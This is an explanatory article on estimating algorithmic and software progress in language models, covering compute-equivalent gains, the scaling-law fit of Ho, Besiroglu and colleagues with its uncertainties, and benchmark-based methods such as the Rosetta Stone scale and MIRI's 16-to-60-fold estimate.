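# Measuring what drives AI progress: meta-analysis of published results and controlled experiments

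## What is measured, and in what unit

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models have improved quickly since the early 2010s, partly because developers use far more computing power to train them and partly because they use it more efficiently. Two lines of research estimate how much each cause contributed. One applies statistics to models that companies and universities have already built and described. The other trains new models, usually small ones, and changes chosen ingredients while holding the rest fixed. Both tend to report the factor by which the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. Estimates of that factor run from about 1.5 to well over 10.

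### Compute, loss and the scaling law

The parameters of a model are the adjustable numbers in its network. Its training text comes in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. During pretraining, the long initial phase, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software shifts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Later phases, known together as post-training, teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. For N parameters and D tokens it comes to roughly

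C ≈ 6ND

because each parameter enters into about two operations per token when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out the correction. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP by this rule. Researchers do not all count N alike. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, include only the parameters in the network's linear layers. The choice matters mostly for small models, where the tables that translate between tokens and numbers hold a large share of all parameters.

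Two common measures of performance are loss and benchmark scores. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Benchmarks are sets of test questions with scored answers. Loss changes smoothly with scale, which makes it convenient for fitting curves, but it depends on the test text, so it is a poor way to compare models trained on different corpora. Benchmark scores allow that comparison, but they are noisier and good models soon reach a ceiling.

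A scaling law is a fitted formula that connects these quantities. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite network, and B/D^β is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. Later papers such as *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) use the rounded constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

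For DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.99 (1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251). For DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163). Both models had the same compute budget, but Gopher's developers put too much of it into network size. Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range of benchmarks. The exact decimals are not very reliable, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* and found that the published constants match the underlying data badly, partly because rounding them biases the predictions.

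### What the formula leaves out

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list three inputs to AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. Counting data quantity and data quality separately makes four drivers, but the scaling law contains only compute and data quantity. Compute enters through N and D together, and data quantity is D. Because compute already reflects data quantity, crediting them separately risks double counting.

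The constants E, A, B, α and β reflect data quality and algorithms, which have no symbols of their own in the formula. Better-filtered text or a better network design would change one or more of these values and give a new curve. "Algorithms" here covers the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the rest of the training recipe, including how a budget is split between parameters and tokens. The largest architectural change of the period was the move from LSTMs, networks that process text one token after another, to the Transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all later language models. Some researchers let the constants vary by calendar year, which lets them use the scaling law to measure progress.

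### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Improvements in AI are measured in different units, so nobody can say whether ten per cent more correct answers on a mathematics test is a larger improvement than ten per cent lower perplexity. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed training compute as a common unit, because more of it improves performance on almost everything. If a model with an improvement uses training compute C, and a model without it would need C′ to perform equally well, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

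If an old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁰, the gain is 4. Gopher and Chinchilla can be compared in the same way. With the constants above, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens matches Gopher's loss of 1.99 using about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³. The gain is about 3.4, and it comes entirely from the split between parameters and tokens, with the same architecture and text quality.

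A gain measured on one set of tasks may not hold on others. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator and a search engine. It outscored GPT-3 on questions of fact, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute. Measured as a multiple of training compute, the gain is therefore more than 20 on those questions, but it could easily be 1, meaning no improvement, on tasks where a calculator doesn't help.

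The definition has a further ambiguity, which Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI (an organisation that collects data on AI models), pointed out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). One can ask how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match the models of 2024, or how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match the models of 2020. These questions have the same answer only if the gain is equal at every scale, though people often treat them as the same question. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), therefore define the gain as a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. Any single number for the gain is then the value of f at one chosen compute budget, measured against one chosen older method, the reference algorithm.

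Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the gain. A run of 10²² FLOP using a method with a gain of 4 is equivalent to a run of 4 × 10²² FLOP using the older method. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute in pretraining grows more than tenfold a year, with raw compute contributing about 4.5-fold. By the same measure, GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI released about four years earlier.

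Many studies report a halving time, the number of months in which the required compute falls by half. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h). Eight months, a figure Epoch AI has often quoted for language models, gives 2^(12/8), or 2.83 a year. Six months gives 4 a year, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 a year.

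### A residual, and what falls into it

Researchers can't observe the quality of AI methods directly, so they usually infer it from the growth in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this to how economists measure productivity. Economists subtract the contribution of extra labour and capital from output growth and call the remainder productivity growth (the Solow residual). In AI, the corresponding model is capability = A × T, where A is the efficiency of the methods and T is training compute. Capability is measured on a scale that would rise in proportion to compute if methods didn't change, so dividing it by compute gives A. Suppose this year's best models use 5 times as much compute as last year's, but last year's methods would have needed 15 times as much to match their performance.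 The year's software progress is then a factor of 3 (15 / 5).

A residual includes the effects of everything unmeasured. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gets much of the large one's ability with little additional compute. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the compute, an apparent efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. But the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Developers who tune their models to popular benchmarks also inflate the residual, because scores then rise faster than general ability.

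The residual also includes gains from better data, yet most of the literature calls all of it "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, for instance, uses that phrase for algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, calls the label misleading because he thinks most of what remains after accounting for compute comes from better text. "Software progress" is the safer name for the total, and "algorithmic gain" can then mean the part that architecture, optimizer and training method contribute when the data stay the same.

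Even within one data set, the measured efficiency gain depends heavily on which improvements are included. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that algorithmic improvements available to all developers raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the whole sample period, while the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The larger figure also includes techniques private to one developer and innovations specific to one model.

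### Two ways of estimating it

The observational method, or meta-analysis, starts with a list of existing models and each one's estimated training compute, measured capability and release date. The researcher can then fix a level of performance and plot how the compute of the models that reach it falls over time, or fit a formula that relates capability to compute and date across all the models. Epoch AI does something like this with its *capabilities index*, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical analysis of frontier models divides the rise in the index between more compute and better software. The method's great strength is covering the models people care about at their real size, but its data are a weakness because developers often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful for long.

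In a controlled experiment, the researcher trains the models. In an ablation, the researcher reverts one component of a modern recipe to its older form and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. A broader design tests combinations of whole recipes and whole data sets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. Because the researcher decides what changes, the cause of a difference in performance is much clearer. But training is expensive, which limits the size of these experiments. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the largest commercial runs have probably passed 10²⁶, ten million times as much.

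The word "meta-analysis" may make the observational method sound more capable than it is. A medical meta-analysis pools the results of controlled trials. Each trial compares treated and untreated patients, so it provides an estimate of the treatment's effect, and pooling these estimates mainly reduces noise. The AI version pools the performance of separately built models, none of which has a counterpart that differs only in its optimizer or training text. Two models a year apart usually differ in size, data, developer and purpose all at once, and adding more such models does not remove a bias common to all of them.

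### The spread of estimates

Bengio and colleagues report that training methods become 2 to 6 times more efficient each year. That range comes from one observational study, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), whose central estimate is 3. Ho's February 2026 literature survey, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists that study alongside observational estimates by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), and by Aaron Scher in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ho's best guess, including post-training, is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

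Controlled experiments give much lower numbers. Patel and Han measured a gain of 1.57× a year for recipes and data together. Gundlach and colleagues measured a total gain of 7.9× between an LSTM and a modern Transformer at very small scale. They then multiplied this by rough figures from the literature for innovations they did not test, including better data and tokenizers, and got 75.8× for 2012 to 2023, or about 1.5× a year.

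| Source | Basis | Coverage | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Published models | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 (95% interval 1.5 to 64) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Published models | Mostly pretraining | 3 (95% interval 2 to 40) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Published models | Mostly pretraining | 6 by the main approach, 10 and 20 by two others |
| MIRI | Published models | 2023–2025, with post-training | 16 to 60 |
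| Ho | Judgement after a survey | All training | 10 (80% interval 2 to 50) |
| Patel and Han | Controlled experiment | Pretraining up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiment plus literature figures | Small-scale pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 1.5 |

The interval for the 2024 study is wider here than the 2 to 6 in Bengio and colleagues because Ho's survey takes it from a later calculation on updated data. The rows also differ in coverage, since some include post-training and others don't, and the experiments use only public recipes and corpora. Still, the gap between the estimates becomes very large as it compounds. Over six years, a yearly factor of 1.57 multiplies efficiency by 15, a factor of 3 by 729, and a factor of 10 by a million. Ho finds his own figure hard to reconcile with the models, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from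 the end of 2024, came out almost six years apart and their designs do not look radically different to him.

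## Fitting a scaling law to published results

The threefold yearly gain in the table above comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Much of the later work disputes this study. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments to find which inventions could add up to its most striking number, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Two of the 2024 study's nine authors, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, had already used the same approach on image recognition.

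The study fitted one formula to all its models at once, with publication date as a variable alongside parameters and data. The coefficients on the date measure how quickly everything other than scale improved.

### The data

The fit requires each model's perplexity on a standard test text, publication date, number of parameters and training data size. Ho and colleagues collected over 400 models from about 200 papers, including 25 that they tested themselves. Around 231 had all four values and met the study's other conditions. These models date from 2012 to 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude of training compute. Slightly more than half use designs older than the Transformer, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM.

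The test texts are WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older corpus of newspaper text. None of them is demanding for a modern model, but researchers have reported perplexity on them for many years, and few other measurements allow a comparison between a network from 2014 and one from 2022.

The fit excludes models that look things up in an external store, compressed models, and models distilled from larger ones, because these were expected to scale differently. The large apparent gains from distillation, such as DistilBERT's, should therefore not affect this estimate. A single paper often reports many versions of one design (one contributed 14 models), and treating them all as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is. The main fit therefore uses at most three models per paper, which removes another 35 or 50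 models (the paper reporting the fit gives both figures).

### From the scaling law to a halving time

The starting point is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Ho and colleagues assume that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data. A model with N parameters and D training tokens, published at date Y, behaves as if it had

N_eff = N · e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

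where Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. Nothing in the scaling law implies that efficiency grows exponentially with the calendar. It is a modelling choice, and the simplest one that gives a constant percentage gain each year. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

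with α_year = α·α′ and β_year = β·β′. Each of the two loss terms now shrinks by a fixed percentage a year, even if nobody builds a larger model or gathers more text.

Effective data doubles when e^(β′(Y − Y₀)) reaches 2, which takes ln 2/β′ years. This is also the time in which the data needed for a given loss falls by half. Since β′ = β_year/β, and the same reasoning holds for parameters, the two halving times in years are

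T_D = (β/β_year) · ln 2 and T_N = (α/α_year) · ln 2

Training compute is about 6ND, so the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency. Growth rates are inversely proportional to halving times, which gives

T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^(−1)

Suppose the parameters needed for a given loss halve every 24 months and the data needed halve every 12 months. Then the compute needed halves every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. Multiplying the yearly factors gives the same result, since 1.41 for parameters times 2 for data is 2.83, which is the yearly factor for a halving time of 8 months.

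The preferred fit in the paper has α = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036. These values give halving times of almost 12 years for parameters and 9.2 months for data, which combine to 8.7 months for compute. The paper's median is 8.4 months, and the small difference is about what rounding the coefficients would produce.

Because a halving time is a ratio, it depends on the exponents as much as on the yearly improvement. With these coefficients, a year of progress shrinks the data term by only about 3.5%. But when β is 0.04, adding data shrinks that term very slowly, so a 3.5% reduction has the same effect as using about 2.5 times as much data. If β were 0.37, roughly the value from controlled experiments, the same reduction would be equivalent to using only 1.1 times as much. Ho and colleagues noticed that their exponents were far below those of Hoffmann and colleagues and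 close to those in a scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. They attribute this to the fact that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the two laws have similar slopes over much of the range. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, instead suspects a bias in the method.

### Choosing the formula

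The equation above doesn't specify whether the constants A and B, the exponents or the yearly rates differ between test texts, or whether progress improves the use of parameters, data or both. Ho and colleagues fitted 90 candidate models, combining 15 versions of the formula with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero unless the data support them.

The paper compares the candidate formulas by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means removing one language model from the dataset, fitting the formula to the rest, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for every model. A formula that just fits noise does badly on this test. The best candidate had an average squared error of 0.0485 and a separate rate of progress for each test text. The paper's preferred formula is simpler and had an error of 0.0486. It was preferred because only A and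 B differ between test texts, so it gives a single rate of progress. Its predictions for held-out models account for about 91% of the variation in loss (R² of about 0.91). Formulas with no date in them had errors of at least 0.063, so the date contains information that parameters and data lack.

The authors' preferred formula also leaves out irreducible loss by setting E to zero. They had trouble getting plausible values for E from their data, and they argue that leaving it out hardly changes the rate of progress. When they put E back in as a check, the halving time was 8.8 months instead of 8.4. This check is weaker than it looks because the fitted E for WikiText-103 was almost exactly zero, which made the two formulas nearly the same. Hoffmann and colleagues found an E of 1.69 on their own text, and the check does not show how a value that large would affect the halving time. The authors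 do warn against using their fitted constants to plan the size of new models.

The choice of exponents matters more for the later debate. In the preferred formula, α and β are the same for every network and every year, so an improvement saves the same percentage of parameters or data at every scale. Progress could also have made the exponents steeper, in which case the savings would grow with scale. There was already some reason to expect this, since other researchers had found that recurrent networks and Transformers scale differently. The authors tried three formulas of this kind:

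- With progress only through exponents that change over time, the error was 0.063, about as bad as with no progress at all.
- With changing exponents and the ordinary yearly gain together, the error was 0.0486, level with the preferred formula.
- With the ordinary yearly gain and separate exponents for Transformers, the error was 0.050.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues kept the exponents fixed because the ordinary yearly gain accounted for most of the progress in the combined formula. That is a reasonable way to choose a main specification, but it isn't evidence that the exponents stayed the same. They later corrected errors in their dataset for the NeurIPS version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*. On the corrected data, the combined formula (0.046) and the one with separate exponents for Transformers (0.044) both predicted slightly better than the preferred formula (0.047). The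 differences are small, and the data are compatible with either fixed or changing exponents.

The form of the equation can matter a lot. Another rejected candidate replaced parameters and data with a single term for total compute and produced halving times of only 1 to 5 months. The paper rejects it as misspecified because it implies that a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens would perform as well as one with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. That objection is sound. The paper also reports that the formula predicts very poorly, which was true in the preprint, where its error was 0.72. On the corrected data, however, the error was 0.055, only about a fifth higher than the preferred formula's, so cross-validation alone would not give a strong reason to reject it.

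### The estimate and its uncertainty

With the preferred formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.7 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho and colleagues obtained the interval by bootstrapping. They drew 100 random samples with replacement from their dataset, refitted the formula to each, and calculated the interval from the spread of results. With 100 samples, each end of a 95% interval depends on only two or three refits. The interval accounts only for which models happened to be in the dataset and leaves out the possibility that the formula is wrong.

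To allow for the possibility that they had chosen the wrong formula, they pooled the results of the ten candidate formulas that did best in cross-validation. The median doubling time was 7.8 months, close to the main result, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. These limits correspond to gains of 256 times and 1.6 times a year.

The fit estimates total progress much more reliably than the separate contributions of parameters and data. Neither α_year nor β_year alone differs significantly from zero. Refits that show more progress in the use of parameters tend to show less in the use of data, so the two errors largely cancel in the sum, which was positive in about 95% of 1,000 refits. The worked example's figures of almost 12 years for parameters and 9 months for data are therefore unreliable. Anson Ho, the study's first author, wrote in his 2026 survey for Epoch AI that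 small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split, while the total for compute stayed much more stable.

The authors also tested whether progress had sped up or slowed down. They let the rate differ before and after a chosen year by adding a variable that is 0 for earlier models and 1 for later ones, and tried cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. With a cutoff at the start of 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, progress was much faster afterwards. With the other cutoffs, it was usually only slightly faster. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but acknowledged that the test had too little statistical power to detect a smaller one. The data are thin before 2017, so the earlier rate is hard to estimate.

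The numbers are different in the conference version, for which Ho and colleagues corrected the data and changed how they pooled the formulas. Several of the previous top ten were the same formula with different regularisation strengths, so they now include each formula only once, at its best strength. The table compares the two versions and includes several checks on particular choices. A model's "passes" are the number of times its developers trained it on the same data.

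| Variant of the fit | Preprint: months to halve (95% interval) | Conference version: months to halve (95% interval unless marked) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Irreducible loss included | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (90%: 2.4 to 10.8) |
| Vocabulary size included | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (90%: 2.6 to 11.8) |
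| All models from each paper, with their correlation modelled | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (90%: 1.5 to 9.9) |
| Repeated passes counted in full | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| The same, with unknown pass counts set to one | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Repeated passes counted with diminishing returns | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| The same, with unknown pass counts set to one | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

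A negative halving time means that the compute requirement rose over time, so one of these variants shows no statistically significant progress. The paper treats this variant as unreliable because it counts the hundredth pass through a small dataset as if it were new text. Most of the other medians lie between 3 and 9 months. This supports the conclusion that methods improved quickly, by between 2.5 and 16 times a year, but doesn't establish a more precise rate.

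The interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year in Ho's survey for Epoch AI corresponds to the 2 to 22 months in the abstract of the conference version: 2^(12/2) is 64, and 2^(12/22) is about 1.5. Ho labels this a 95% interval, but the 90% given in the abstract is probably correct, since an appendix gives a wider 95% interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months, or 1.4 to about 10,000 times a year. Rounding also has a large effect at the fast end, where the unrounded limit of 1.7 months gives 133 times a year instead of 64. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest values but include them for transparency.

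The study's code also contained a bug, which Parker Whitfill found. According to Ho's survey, the bug didn't change the numbers much, and it is not the reason for the wider interval.

### The 22,000-fold gain

The study's best-known number, a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues applied the pooled halving time of 7.8 months to the period from 2014, the date of the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute, to 2023. At that pace, a 22,000-fold gain takes 14.4 halvings, or about 9.4 years. They roughly estimate that the compute developers actually used grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute.

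Because the gains compound, the 22,000 figure is very sensitive to the halving time. Over exactly nine years, the preferred formula's halving time of 8.4 months gives about a 7,400-fold gain, while the conference version's 6.1 months gives about 210,000. The ends of the preprint's 95% interval give about 190 and 17 million. If the trend was steady, the gain was probably in the thousands or more, but 22,000 is too uncertain to treat as a measurement.

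Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold reduction in compute, and the paper's dataset doesn't contain even a 10,000-fold one. To see the full reduction, someone would have had to train a network with 2014 methods on an enormous amount of compute, so that a later model could match it with 22,000 times less. Early researchers didn't have that much compute. The lack of a direct example is therefore not evidence against the figure, but the figure depends entirely on the formula being right far outside the range of compute that people used in 2014.

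The paper states that it gives no compelling evidence that very small models with every modern improvement could match much larger ones, because some innovations may help only large models, and some older designs, including the LSTM, can be more efficient than the Transformer at small scale. A reader who sees only "22,000 times more efficient" would easily infer that small models could match larger ones.

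Later papers often attach the 22,000-fold gain to a longer period than the 9.4 years the extrapolation covers. Gundlach and colleagues date it from 2012 to 2023, which is the span of the dataset. Spreading the gain over eleven years lowers the implied rate from 2.9 times a year to 2.5. If the 7.8-month halving time held for all eleven years, the total gain would be about 120,000-fold.

### What the estimate assumes

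The halving time is a fair summary of the period only if several assumptions hold. The paper tests some of them and discusses most of the others.

- Methods improve at a constant percentage rate. The tests with cutoff years allow one change of pace, but they can't detect a modest one, and they can't detect several changes that offset each other.
- All developers have equally good methods at a given date. The formula contains the date but nothing about who built the model. As Whitfill points out, this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than universities, in 2025. Ho's survey for Epoch AI calls the assumption "clearly false". It would do little harm if the differences between developers were unrelated to the size of their models, but there is no guarantee of that.
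- An improvement saves the same percentage at every scale, for recurrent networks as well as Transformers. The formulas with varying exponents relax this assumption, and the data do not distinguish them clearly from the preferred one.
- The effects of scale and date are separable. Newer models also tend to be larger, so part of any improvement could be due to either. Ho and colleagues tried fitting the formula to the non-Transformers alone, which halved the data, and got a central estimate of 8.8 months with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8.
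- Dataset size is the right measure of D. The preferred formula ignores repeated passes, although some papers report 100 to 1,000 of them. The last four rows of the table show how much the answer moves when the authors count them.
- Perplexities from different papers are comparable. A year of progress in the main estimate lowers perplexity by about 10%. In one LSTM, splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words lowered it by about 30%, as much as three years of estimated progress. The authors found that a correction for vocabulary size barely changed their result. They did not correct for context length, the amount of preceding text that a model can use for each prediction. By their rough calculation, longer contexts may have lowered loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as the measured progress did.
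- Everything else that lowers the loss counts as better methods, even training text that merely resembles the test. In a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, with the total amount of text unchanged, reduced WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59.

Ho and colleagues found that roughly 13% of the models in their dataset had trained on the test text itself. When they refitted the formula to the 85% that had used only the official training portion, the halving time was 5.7 months, compared with 6.1 for the full dataset. This contamination therefore does not seem to explain the result.

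They also ran a check that needs no scaling law, by picking a well-known model, finding later ones with nearly the same perplexity, and measuring how quickly the training compute fell. In the preprint by Ho and colleagues, compute halved every 14.9 months at the perplexity of Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model from 2019, but every 5.9 months at that of GPT-2 and 6.9 at that of Gopher. The corrected data gave halving times of 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 for another Transformer, ALiBi. Both are longer than the main estimate but within the pooled range. Each trend rests on only a few models, and the choice of reference model changed the preprint's estimate by a factor of 2.5, so they relied on the scaling law instead.

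## Tracking the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score

The 2024 perplexity study compared models of equal perplexity only as a check on its fitted formula. Other researchers have made this comparison their main method, usually with benchmark scores instead of perplexity. They choose a level of performance, find the first model that reached it, and look for later models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. On a plot of the logarithm of compute against release date, these record-setting models should fall roughly along a line, and its slope is the rate of software progress. A slope of one order of magnitude a year means the required compute falls tenfold each year.

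### Two models and the time between them

Ho's survey for Epoch AI compares GPT-3, released in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in August 2025. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Epoch AI converted the difference in score into compute using the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU score among OpenAI's earlier GPT models, and got an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Over a little more than five years, that compounds to between 40 and 4,000 times. The earlier GPT models also improved in method as they grew, so some of the score increase attributed to compute came from better methods, which pushes the estimate down. The estimate is pushed up because gpt-oss-20b reasons at length before it answers, which GPT-3 didn't do.

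Aaron Scher of MIRI worked through a pair with a much shorter gap. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³, an eleventh as much, and scored higher. If a later model needs r times less compute and comes out m months after the earlier one, the yearly factor is

r^(12/m)

which here is 11^(12/7.5), or about 46. The newer model saves training compute but not running costs. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete one set of tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates that the tests cost about $38 to run instead of $3.40.

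Because the exponent is 12/m, errors in compute estimates matter much more when the models were released close together. A twofold error changes the yearly factor by only 1.4 if the models are two years apart, but by 4 at six months and by 4,096 at one month. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this pair gives progress of 5¹², or 244 million times a year, but the fivefold gap reflects a difference in efficiency between two companies in the summer of 2025. Similarly, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after xAI's Grok 3, with similar performance and roughly a tenth of the compute, but a week is too short for the field's methods to have plausibly improved tenfold.

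### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Long gaps are hard to find because most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b determines how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests together. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The fit uses no dates and no compute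 figures, so this steady rise is a finding and not an assumption.

To estimate software progress, Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from scaling up, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

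Dividing by k inside an exponent makes the answer very sensitive to k, which rests on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20 and implies progress of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12 and implies 20. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They also tried several alternatives:

| Approach in the Rosetta Stone study | Yearly factor |
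|---|---|
| Main estimate, most capable models | 6 (1 to 50 across the Llama families) |
| Same k, models with the best methods at each date | 9 (3 to 40) |
| k from all models with known compute, most capable models | 2.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5) |
| Regression of capability on compute and date together | 20 (95% interval 7 to 40) |
| Direct comparison of models of similar capability | Median 10 (2 to 400) |

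Fitting k to all models at once gives a low rate for the same reason as in the GPT-3 example. Newer models had both more compute and better methods, so fitting a curve without dates counts the gains from both as gains from compute. The regression in the fourth row includes the date, but, as in the perplexity study, the effects of compute and date are hard to separate. Its yearly gain at fixed compute is 0.37 units. Combined with the factor of 20, this implies a k of about 0.12, close to the Llama 3.1 value.

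For the direct comparison, Ho and colleagues again used the "lines on a graph" method. They divided the scale into bands 0.3 units wide and, within each band, fitted a line through the models that set new records for low compute. In the ten bands with enough models, the compute needed fell each year by factors of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400. The two largest factors come from overlapping bands (1.2 to 1.5 and 1.3 to 1.6), so they are not independent evidence of very fast progress.

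They also reversed the comparison by holding compute roughly constant and measuring how quickly capability rose. The median rise was 0.4 units a year, which, with a k of 0.168, corresponds to needing about 11 times less compute each year for the same capability. The main estimate, the regression and the direct comparisons all use the same capability scores and compute estimates, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate data.

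### Sixteen or sixty times a year

Scher's December 2025 analysis used the direct method throughout. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. At every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with the least compute to date. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year (1.21 orders of magnitude). The average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold (1.76 orders of magnitude), which he rounded to 60 in the title.

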